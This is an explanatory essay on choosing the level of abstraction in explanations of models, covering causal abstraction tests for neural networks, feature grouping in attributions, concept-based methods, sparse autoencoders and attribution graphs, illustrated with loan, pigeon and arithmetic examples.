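A loan officer who mentions the applicant's debt still has to decide how to describe it. He could write that she owes 12,000, that she owes more than the lender accepts from someone in her position, or that her finances are weak. All three descriptions are true, but they differ in level of abstraction, which is how coarse an explanation's variables are. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed criteria for choosing a level, and interpretability researchers have developed a test of whether a coarse description matches what a network computes.

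### Neither too specific nor too general

The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should include enough to produce the effect and nothing the effect does not require, a condition known as proportionality. He imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things and pecks when shown a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" meets the condition. "Because the card was scarlet" seems too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card, and "because the card was coloured" is too general, since the pigeon ignores blue and green cards.

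The applicant's debt can also be described at three levels. Given her income and her one year in the job, the lender would have approved her if she had owed no more than about 1,670. "She owes 12,000" is too specific, because the lender would also have refused her at 11,000. "She is in debt" is too general, because a debt of 1,000 would not have stopped her. "She owes more than 1,670" is proportionate. But the right level depends on the fact being explained. If she asks why she scored 29 rather than why the lender refused her, the exact debt is proportionate, because a debt of 11,000 would have given her a score of 32.

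In 2000, the psychologists Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng reported that people choose a level by a rule much like Yablo's. In their experiments, people learned which substances made plants bloom, and each substance belonged to both broad and narrow categories of colour and shape. People tended to generalize at the level that maximized this difference:

P(effect given cause) − P(effect without it)

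This is ΔP, the measure used earlier to compare lightning with dry leaves. Here it compares several descriptions of one cause. Suppose the pigeon sees 100 cards, of which 10 are scarlet, 30 are other shades of red, 40 are other colours and 20 are grey, and it pecks at all 40 red cards.

| Description | Pecks when it applies | Pecks when it doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | 10 of 10 | 30 of 90 | 0.67 |
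| Red | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 1 |
| Coloured | 40 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0.5 |

"Scarlet" loses points because the pigeon often pecks at cards that aren't scarlet, and "coloured" loses points because it often ignores cards that are coloured.

The result depends on which cards the pigeon sees. Suppose it misses three of the 30 cards in other shades of red. "Red" now scores 37/40, or 0.93, and "scarlet" scores 1 − 27/90, or 0.70. If the experimenter adds 900 grey cards, "scarlet" rises to 0.97 and "red" stays at 0.93, so the more specific description now scores higher although the pigeon hasn't changed. An explainer who uses this measure therefore has to choose a set of comparison cases, just as someone who uses a feature attribution has to choose a reference case.

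The measure also can't rule out artificial categories. Suppose the pigeon also pecks whenever someone tickles its chin, and someone does so during five of the 20 trials with grey cards. "Red" scores 0.92, but "red or accompanied by a tickle" scores 1, even though most people would say that the pigeon has two separate reasons to peck. To exclude such categories, we need a separate rule about which descriptions are acceptable, and the same is true for neural networks.

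### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. At the computational level, we state what the system computes and why. At the algorithmic level, we describe how it represents the information and what steps it follows. At the implementation level, we describe the physical parts that carry out the steps.

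A network that adds three numbers can be described at three levels. At the computational level, it outputs their sum. At the algorithmic level, it might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first. At the lowest level, it multiplies its states by weights on a particular chip. Many algorithms compute the same sum, and many networks could follow the same algorithm, so an explanation at one level doesn't determine the explanation at the level below.

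Which of the three levels is right depends on the purpose. A user who wonders why the network answered 6 rather than 7 only needs to know that it adds. A developer who wants to know why it fails when the first two numbers are large may need the algorithm, and an engineer who finds that the answers changed on a cheaper chip needs the implementation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* makes the similar point, in its review of the philosophy of science, that several explanations can coexist because they have different goals or simplify in different ways.

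But a description can be at the right level and still be false. If the network adds the last two numbers first, saying that it starts with the first two is wrong, whoever is asking. We can't tell which algorithm the network uses from its answers, because both always give the same sum.

### Testing an algorithm against a network

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) propose a test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* and illustrate it with a network of this kind. They hypothesize that the network adds the first two numbers, keeps a copy of the third, and then adds that copy to the partial sum. This algorithm has two intermediate variables, the partial sum and the copy. It is a causal abstraction of the network if we can assign each variable its own group of neurons so that changing a variable in the algorithm and changing its neurons in the network always have matching effects.

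The researcher changes the neurons by inserting the state they had on another input, as in activation patching. The algorithm predicts what the network should then output. Suppose the network runs on (1, 2, 3) and outputs 6. The researcher runs it again on (4, 5, 7), saves the state of one group of neurons and inserts it into the run on (1, 2, 3). The network should output 12 (9 + 3) if that state holds the sum of the first two numbers, or 13 (1 + 12) if it holds the sum of the last two.

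The choice of the second input determines whether the test can distinguish the two hypotheses. Geiger and colleagues' illustration uses (4, 5, 6), which gives 12 under both hypotheses because each number is 3 higher than the one it replaces. The table shows what each of three inputs can distinguish.

| What the inserted state holds | State from (4, 5, 6) | State from (4, 5, 7) | State from (2, 4, 7) |
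|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of first and second | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Sum of second and third | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Sum of first and third | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| Sum of all three | 15 | 16 | 13 |

Even an output of 12 doesn't prove that the network has already added 4 and 5. The state might hold them separately, and the network might add all three numbers later. To check, the researcher can look for a part of the state that holds only the first number. If inserting that part alone gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, the network has not yet added the first two numbers.

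One swap could also give the right output by chance, so the definition requires a match for every pair of inputs, which means a million pairs for three digits from 0 to 9. The state may still vary in ways that the algorithm ignores, as long as the variation never affects the output. It may differ slightly between 4 + 5 and 3 + 6, or change with the third number. These variations are like the shade of a red card, and leaving them out makes the description proportionate.

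Geiger and colleagues contrast their test with probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's states. They built a network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. They also note that an attribution gives each group of neurons a single number, which does not show what the group represents or what the network combines it with.

They then tried the test on two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contained several words such as "every" and "no", and a known logical procedure supplied the right answers. A network based on BERT, an early language model, got 88% of the answers right and partly matched the procedure, while a simpler network got 46% right and did not match it.

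### Scoring a partial match

Since real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output / swaps tried

This score also needs to be compared with the score a wrong hypothesis would get. If a state holds the sum of the first two digits and a researcher tests for the sum of the last two, the predictions will agree by chance for about 7% of random pairs of inputs. If the network can only answer yes or no, a wrong hypothesis may agree about half the time, so a score of 70% is much less impressive than it would be for a network that outputs a sum.

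A description can also be perfectly accurate but give very little information. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested several algorithms at each of its 12 layers. The hypothesis that the network adds all three numbers at once and outputs the result was perfectly accurate at every layer, but they call it trivial because it describes no intermediate steps. Choosing a level by accuracy alone would always lead to a description like this one.

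### Variables spread over many neurons

A variable may not have any neurons of its own. Suppose s is the sum of the first two numbers, z is the third, and two neurons hold these values:

neuron 1 = 0.6s + 0.8z
neuron 2 = 0.8s − 0.6z

The rest of the network computes 1.4 × neuron 1 + 0.2 × neuron 2, which equals s + z. On (1, 2, 3) the neurons hold 4.2 and 0.6, and on (4, 5, 7) they hold 11 and 3. If the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but gives neuron 1 its value from (4, 5, 7), the output is 15.52. Doing the same with only neuron 2 gives 6.48. Neither result fits any of the hypotheses. But the combination 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2 equals s. If the researcher changes this combination from 3 to 9 and keeps z at 3, the neurons hold 7.8 and 5.4, and the output is 12.

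Geometrically, the researcher has rotated the axes until one lines up with s. For a large network, a program can find the rotation by adjusting the axes until the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. This method is called distributed alignment search. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally defines these swaps, as well as nested swaps, in which the inserted state comes from a run that itself included a swap.

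Without such a method, the test would miss many variables that a network uses. But the researcher is now fitting a mapping to the network, and a flexible enough mapping might fit anything.

### With unrestricted mappings, almost any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping between network and algorithm may be any reversible function instead of a rotation, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that each layer's state still identifies the input, and that for each possible answer, every layer has a state that leads to it. The network must also be large enough to match the algorithm's variables in the right order.

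These assumptions make the mapping very powerful. Because the state identifies the input, the mapping can recover the three input numbers and add any two of them. After a swap, it can select a state that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The mapping then does the addition, and the network only has to turn states into answers.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that a program can learn such mappings in practice. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and an algorithm that first identifies which person is giving something and then names the other. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm matched Pythia language models perfectly even when their weights were still random. It also matched trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task, though less accurately than the random ones. These results go further than the theorem, which covers only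 networks that solve the task.

A smaller network took in two pairs of number lists and classified the pairs as alike if the lists matched in both pairs or in neither. The choice of mapping changed where the algorithm seemed to be in this network. The algorithm matched the network much worse in the third layer than in the first two when the mappings were rotations, but nearly perfectly in all three when the mappings were flexible.

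One reply is to allow only rotations and similar linear mappings. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear score rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible mapping scored nearly 100% throughout training. This looks like good evidence for the restriction, though they say they can't justify it formally. Some networks appear to store information in ways that no linear mapping can capture. The linear score was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear mapping may learn part of the task itself.

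Another reply is to test the mapping on inputs that were not used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for fitting and testing, the flexible mapping scored poorly, which suggests that it had memorized names. Yet it did well on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on which inputs the researcher holds out. It also makes sense to repeat the whole procedure on a network with random weights. If the algorithm fits that network equally well, a high score on the trained network is no evidence of what the network learned.

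These replies restrict which descriptions of networks are acceptable, just as a ban on "red or accompanied by a tickle" would in the pigeon example. Something other than the score has to justify the restriction.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

Strict mappings don't guarantee a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports on a tiny network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true but not both, or it could check for each input whether it is true while the other is false.

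The researchers tested two algorithms and found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. They also searched for circuits first and then tried to interpret each neuron as a logical operation. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error, with an average of about 536 interpretations each.

These explanations have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but they conflict over which algorithm the network follows or where it runs, so they are not merely descriptions at different levels. Larger networks had more such explanations, and fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. It is unclear how far this applies to large language models, which must do much more with their neurons, but nobody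 has shown that the problem disappears in them.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict the network's answers can use any of the 159 mappings. The paper compares this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. But a developer who wants to repair one step needs to know where it is, and two mappings may place it in different neurons. The developer can then make the repair on a copy of the network and see which mapping predicted the result.

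### Explanatory virtues

If several explanations pass the same test, we might choose between them as scientists choose between theories. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect the qualities that philosophers of science have recommended for this purpose and define most of them mathematically. They call them explanatory virtues and argue that an explanation with more of them is more likely to be true. The main ones include:

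| Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the known data probable |
| Fruitfulness | It makes new data probable |
| Simplicity | It has few parts, a short description or a short program |
| Co-explanation | It accounts for several results together better than one at a time |
| Being hard to vary | No small edit gives a better balance of accuracy and complexity |
| Lawfulness | It relies on general principles about networks |

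To measure co-explanation, the least obvious of these criteria, Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide the probability of all the data together by the product of the separate probabilities and take the logarithm. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Each toss has a probability of ½ of landing heads, but two heads in a row also have a probability of ½, not ¼. The ratio is 2, which gives one bit of co-explanation. An explanation of a network likewise gains co-explanation if it attributes success at two tasks to one shared component.

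By these standards, Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations highly for accuracy and testable predictions, but poorly for co-explanation, unification (connecting different phenomena) and lawfulness. They give the low ratings because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and have few general principles about which circuits to expect.

The virtues don't always determine which explanation to choose. They can conflict, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers have no agreed measure of simplicity. The choice of measure affects, for instance, how many features a sparse autoencoder should learn. In the XOR experiments, simplicity could not single out one explanation. A trained network also need not be simple, so preferring simple explanations could lead researchers to a neat algorithm that the network doesn't follow.

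Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that compact proofs are a promising way to weigh accuracy against simplicity. A researcher uses an explanation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least a certain level. A better explanation gives a higher guaranteed accuracy, a shorter proof or both. For the network that adds three digits, one proof is to run the network on all 1,000 inputs. If one of its states depends only on the sum of the first two digits, a researcher can instead check that state for all 100 pairs of digits, then check each of the 19 possible sums with each of the 10 possible third digits. This takes 290 checks instead of 1,000, which is a reason to describe the network at the level of partial sums. A false description would not allow this shortcut. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger networks.

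### Networks without clean stages

The results of Pîslar and colleagues suggest that a network may not have a single algorithm, although the methods above assume that there is one to find. In the first four layers of their network, each of the three numbers had its own part of the state. By layer 11, only the total was left. In between, several hypotheses were partly accurate at the same layer, so the network didn't move in distinct steps from separate numbers to a partial sum and then to the total. Of the hypotheses about partial sums, the one that added the first two numbers was the most accurate. Pîslar and colleagues think this is because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number when it processes the second.

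Pîslar and colleagues solve this by letting the algorithm vary with the input. For example, a network might start by adding the first two numbers when the first number is small, and the last two when it is larger. A program assigns as many inputs as possible to each algorithm while keeping accuracy above a chosen threshold, and assigns the rest to the trivial hypothesis. They call the share of inputs with a non-trivial algorithm the strength of the explanation.

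The combinations were stronger than single algorithms when the threshold was high. In a second task, on logical formulas, one combination covered 88% of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while each algorithm in it covered less than half. At a threshold of 80%, a single algorithm could cover all the inputs, so combining algorithms added nothing.

This describes the network more accurately, but it has a weakness that the virtues help to identify. The program assigns each input to whichever algorithm fits it, so it produces a list of inputs, not a reason why the network would process them differently. Such a list is easy to vary, because a researcher can move any input that doesn't fit to another algorithm. The combination would be more convincing if the inputs in each group shared a property that predicted how the network would process new ones.

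Developers can also train a network to have clean stages. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that makes the swaps part of training, so that the network learns to respond to them as a chosen algorithm would. This answers the objection for new networks but doesn't help explain an existing one, since retraining would produce a different model.

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) leaves the original model unchanged and applies this kind of training to a second network that explains it. The original model classifies combinations of images and text, such as memes, and the second network includes a language model that writes a sentence about each decision. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that the second network becomes a causal abstraction of the classifier, but their proof covers the numbers that pass through the language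 model, not the meaning of the sentences. The language model learned what to write from explanations by people who did not know the classifier's real reasons, so a sentence could be wrong even if the numbers matched perfectly.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask the easier question of whether two networks share an algorithm, whatever it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

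No one can check every such network, so they use samples. They alter parts of each network that don't contribute to the behaviour, which gives variants that should still follow the same algorithm. Then they check whether a network's internal states are more like those of its own variant or those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, each should win about half the time. The score is

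1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and s is the number of comparisons that the network's own variant wins. If it wins all 200 comparisons in 100 rounds, the score is 0. If it wins 120, the score is 0.8.

On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one that shares its algorithm, without first having to choose among the possible descriptions of that algorithm.

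The method still depends on some of the assumptions that caused trouble earlier. Researchers need to know which parts of a network don't matter before they can make the variants, and the method compares internal states linearly. Researchers also still have to choose a level. Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks they had built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six algorithms sorted the list first, and the other two counted. The average score was 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups and 0.43 within the sorting group, though the second average apparently includes comparisons of an algorithm with itself.

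Sorting upward and sorting downward are the same algorithm in a coarse description and different algorithms in a finer one. Sun and Toneva therefore define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, and report that definitions that didn't specify a level had absurd consequences. A developer who wants to know whether a finding about one network is likely to hold for another may only need to know that both sort lists. To change how one of them sorts, the developer would also need to know the direction.

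## Choosing the units: inputs, concepts and learned features

Anyone who ranks causes has already decided what counts as one cause. Compared with people the lender only just approved, the loan applicant lost more points on debt than on anything else. But suppose the lender records three kinds of debt separately:

| | Applicant | Just approved, on average | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 1 | 3 | −10 |
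| Credit cards | 5 | 2 | −9 |
| Car loan | 4 | 2 | −6 |
| Income | 30 | 32 | −4 |
| Study loan | 3 | 2 | −3 |

Now the main reason is her time in the job. The formula and the reference case haven't changed, and the three debts still lower her score by 18 points in total. But a letter giving only the two largest reasons would mention her job and her cards, which account for 19 of the 32 points. When debt was counted as one reason, the top two accounted for 28. A lender that preferred not to discuss debt could divide it into parts too small to appear in the letter.

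Merging items has the opposite effect. If the lender treats income and time in the job as one item called "employment", that item lowers her score by 14 points, less than debt as a whole but more than any single debt.

The units of an explanation often follow from how an analyst prepared the data, without anyone choosing them deliberately. Analysts commonly convert a postcode into a separate yes-or-no column for each district. Software that ranks columns by importance may then divide the postcode's effect among so many columns that none ranks near the top. An auditor looking for discrimination by neighbourhood should group those columns before ranking them.

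### Parts that don't add up to the whole

In the loan formula, the points for the three debts add up to the points for debt as a whole. This doesn't always hold when features interact. Suppose another lender approves only people who have low card debt, a small car loan and at least two years in their job. An applicant who fails all three conditions compares herself with someone who meets them all. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, so the difference to divide is −1.

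Whichever condition changes first causes the refusal. Each of the three comes first in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of −⅓, and the two debts together have −⅔. But if the lender treats debt as one item from the start, there are only two items to order, and debt and time in the job have −½ each.

The Owen value is a version of the Shapley value for features grouped in advance. It uses only the orders in which the members of each group change one after another. Here it gives −¼ to each debt and −½ to time in the job, so the debts add up to the value of their group. It also takes less computing. With six features in two groups of three, finding one feature's Shapley value requires comparing 32 sets of the other features, while finding its Owen value requires only eight.

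The Owen value makes the parts consistent with the whole, but it doesn't show which grouping is right. If the applicant thinks of her debts as one problem, −½ is the more useful figure. The lender should choose the groups before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could try several groupings and report the one it likes.

### Pixels and image regions

The finest units for an image classifier are pixels. A typical photograph has about a million, too many to compute exact Shapley values. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, start with large regions instead. Their program, h-Shap, divides the picture into quarters and computes a Shapley value for each, which takes 16 runs of the model, one for every combination of visible and masked quarters. It ignores quarters that contribute nothing, divides the others into quarters again, and stops at a minimum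 size that the user sets. Finding one relevant pixel in a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes at most 160 runs.

h-Shap's guarantee depends on the assumption that an image is labeled positive whenever any part of it shows the target. A blood smear, for example, counts as infected if it contains one infected cell. A spider classifier that required all eight legs to be visible would break this assumption. When h-Shap examines one quarter of an image, it masks the other three, so if the legs extend across several quarters, no piece of that quarter would affect the label.

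The minimum region size sets the explanation's level of abstraction. Teneggi and colleagues suggest that a specialist may learn more from a coarse region than from exact pixels. This seems right for a doctor who wants to know which cell is infected. A region much larger than a cell would include healthy neighbours, and a much smaller one would mark fragments that mean nothing to the doctor.

Whatever the size of the regions, a heat map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If the map highlights a spider's legs, the classifier may have responded to their number, thinness or colour. In Rudin's example, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look much alike, although the reasons for the two labels almost certainly differ.

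Readers tend to fill this gap with their own guesses. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that a highlighted passage can seem to support a model's answer even when the answer is wrong. To find out what mattered about the legs, a researcher could recolour them or remove two and run the classifier again, but the units would then be concepts such as colour and number rather than regions.

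### Concepts that people name

One way to test a concept is to find a direction in the network's internal states that stands for it. Been Kim and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 and called the direction a concept activation vector. To test whether a classifier uses stripes to recognize zebras, a researcher follows these steps:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a comparison set of other photographs.
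2. Run the network on both sets and save its states at one layer.
3. Fit a simple linear classifier that separates the two sets of states, and take the direction that leads most directly from the comparison side to the striped side.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, measure how fast the score for "zebra" rises as the state moves in that direction.

The result is the share of zebra photographs for which the score rises. It describes the network's general behaviour in a word people already use, which a heat map can't do.

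However, the direction may include more than the concept. Suppose a state has two numbers, and the first tracks stripes while the second tracks grass. The striped photographs were mostly taken on grassland, so their average state is (4, 5), while the comparison photographs average (1, 1). A simple way to find the direction is to subtract the comparison average from the striped average, which gives (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length one. Now suppose the score for "zebra" is twice the second number, so stripes have no effect on it. Moving one unit in the "stripes" direction still raises the score by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that stripes matter.

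A better comparison set prevents this. If the other photographs also show grassland and average (1, 5), the direction is (1, 0) and the score doesn't change. The comparison set, like a reference case, determines what the result is about. Kim and colleagues also repeat the test with different random comparison sets and reject concepts that do no better than random directions. This protects against chance results, but not against grass that appears in nearly all the striped photographs.

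Developers can also build the concepts into a new model. In a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020, one part of the network predicts a list of concepts from the picture, and another part predicts the label from those concepts alone. For arthropods, the list might include the number of legs and whether the animal has wings. A biologist who sees that the model has predicted the wrong number of legs can correct it and get a new label. But somebody has to choose the concepts in advance and record them for the training pictures.

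A concept score can carry information that the concept's name doesn't suggest. Spiders and ticks both have eight legs and no wings, so correct yes-or-no values for those two concepts can't distinguish them. But a model that scores "has wings" between 0 and 1 might learn to give spiders 0.02 and ticks 0.08, and the second part of the network could then use 0.05 as the dividing line. A reader would see "eight legs, no wings" as the explanation for both labels. If a biologist corrected a tick's wing score to exactly 0, the model would classify it as a spider.

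Rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1 removes the hidden information, but the model then can't distinguish spiders from ticks until someone adds another concept, such as a narrow waist. So if a model is more accurate than its list of concepts should allow, its concept scores may contain hidden information.

### Features that a program learns

With both of these methods, researchers find only concepts they thought of testing. They could look at single neurons instead, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the concepts again without a list from anyone. It has two steps:

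f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is an internal state of the network under study. The encoder turns it into f, a list with one number for each learned feature, and σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the state. Each feature has a direction, and x̂ is the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its number in f, plus a constant. Training makes this total as small as possible:

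‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a penalty that grows with the activity in f)

The first term measures the error in rebuilding the state, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on using many features. Some versions fix the number of active features instead of using a penalty.

Training produces directions without names, so researchers name each feature by reading the texts on which it is active, or by having a language model write a description from those texts. They can then test the description by having a second language model use it to predict where the feature will be active.

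The researcher also chooses the autoencoder's dictionary size, which is the number of features it can learn. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with pictures of red, green and blue circles, squares and triangles. A dictionary of six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Both rebuild the pictures perfectly, but training favours the larger dictionary because it gets a lower penalty. That dictionary has no single feature for blue, so a developer who asks whether blue affected an output has to examine three.

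Larger dictionaries can also split a broad concept into narrow ones. A feature for punctuation marks may become separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. As with the applicant's debts, a cause that would rank first as a single item can rank lower when it is split into several.

Absorption is harder to notice. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature was active on words such as "she" and "girl" and on names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature was not active on "Lily", which had its own feature.

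To see why this happens, suppose "female" has the direction (1, 0) and whatever is peculiar to Lily has the direction (0, 1), so the state for "Lily" is (1, 1). Rebuilding that state from the two separate directions takes two active features, but a single "Lily" feature with the direction (1, 1) can do it alone. The penalty therefore favours switching off the "female" feature for this name. Someone who looked only at that feature might conclude that the model doesn't represent Lily as female, even though the "Lily" feature carries that information.

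### Is there a right dictionary?

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal the network's true units. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. They tested eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 small.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether a dictionary was complete by adding features to it from a larger one. A feature that reduced the reconstruction error contained information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that increased the error mostly repeated what was already there. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the paper sorted features by how closely their directions matched. Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. One of these was active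 on the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary was much worse at reconstructing states where that phrase occurred, so it was missing information and not just describing the phrase more coarsely.

To test whether sparse autoencoder features were indivisible, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It rewrote each direction as a combination of simpler ones, about four on average. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with "E". Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

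This is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries are combinations of simpler directions. They may be more than that, because the simpler directions accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original ones. The study also covered only two language models and no very large dictionaries. These limits don't affect Leask and colleagues' advice to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. A small dictionary may be better for finding out whether a model recognizes famous people, but a large one is needed to find out what it associates with Einstein.

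### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues try to avoid choosing a single dictionary size. Their Matryoshka autoencoder contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the smaller ones. In their main experiment, on the language model Gemma 2 2B, the smallest had 2,048 features and the largest 65,536. Training minimizes the sum of the errors of all the dictionaries, so each has to rebuild the state as well as it can without the features that only the larger ones contain.

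This discourages absorption. In the "Lily" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "female" feature but not "Lily". With the "female" feature off, the smallest dictionary reconstructs (1, 1) as (0, 0), a squared error of 2. With it on, the reconstruction is (1, 0) and the error falls to 1. The "female" feature therefore stays on for "Lily", and the larger dictionaries add what is specific to the name.

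The researchers measured absorption with features for the first letter of a word. With an average of 40 active features per word, the nested autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard one. It also needed one feature per letter on average, while the standard one needed three. The nested version accounted for 70% of the variation in the states instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer, but these are small drawbacks for anyone who needs broad and narrow features side by side.

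But the researcher still chooses the sizes, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will appear when someone retrains the autoencoder or changes how many features may be active. So although nesting reduces splitting and absorption, it doesn't produce a canonical set of units. The tests relied mostly on automatic scores, and Bussmann and colleagues call for research on whether people find the features easier to interpret.

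### From features to an attribution graph

A list of active features doesn't show how they produce an output, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) connect them in a graph in *Circuit Tracing*. They use a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of the neurons in certain layers instead of rebuilding a state. Its features can therefore stand in for those neurons, forming a replacement model with the rest of the network. In a test on a small language model, the replacement predicted the same next word as the original about half the time.

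To explain one output, they add corrections so that the replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt. They then draw an attribution graph, in which each point is an active feature, a word in the prompt, a correction or a possible output. Each line shows how much one point contributes directly to another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines, so a program removes the points with the least influence on the output. For one prompt, they show what different amounts of pruning cost:

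| Points left in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features or words in the graph, rather than from corrections or parts the program removed. A graph of 27 nodes is nearly readable, but it omits much of the model's computation.

To simplify further, people group the points by hand into what Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers treat them as one because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features contribute to the same later features. If the model were translating the word, its first letter would hardly matter, and a different grouping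 might be more useful. The researchers tried automatic methods, but none produced all the groupings they needed.

They accept that the features are often at the wrong level of abstraction. In one test, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general feature for saying "during" that was active on all of them. They found none. Larger transcoders had even narrower features, while smaller ones would capture less of the computation. Grouping features by hand avoids this problem for a single prompt but makes prompts hard to compare, since different features in a group may be active on each.

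Some causes are missing from the graph however the units are grouped, because the method takes the network's attention patterns as given. When the researchers asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature had marked that option as correct. It didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Finer units would not fix this, because the omitted step isn't made of these units.

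### Testing a group of features

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their graph suggests that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also includes a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

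The researchers tested this in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

They fixed the groups and their labels before running these tests, so they could not adjust a group to fit the result. Some effects on other features were bound to agree with the graph because of how the method changes the features. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is better evidence, since nothing in the method guaranteed that answer.

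Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small part of the mechanism. Clear diagrams of this kind come from those successes, and most prompts didn't produce one.

### How much do the labels explain?

Pafla and colleagues use these two papers as a case study and argue that the explanation depends on human categories and labels. The researchers decide which features belong together and what to call them, and the graph makes sense only after they have done so. People risk mistaking categories they imposed on a system for ones they discovered in it.

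Some evidence supports this criticism. In a graph about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues grouped several features under his name, including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to him. They also say that their descriptions are typically much too coarse to match exactly when a feature is active. A reader can't tell either of these things from a box labeled "Michael Jordan".

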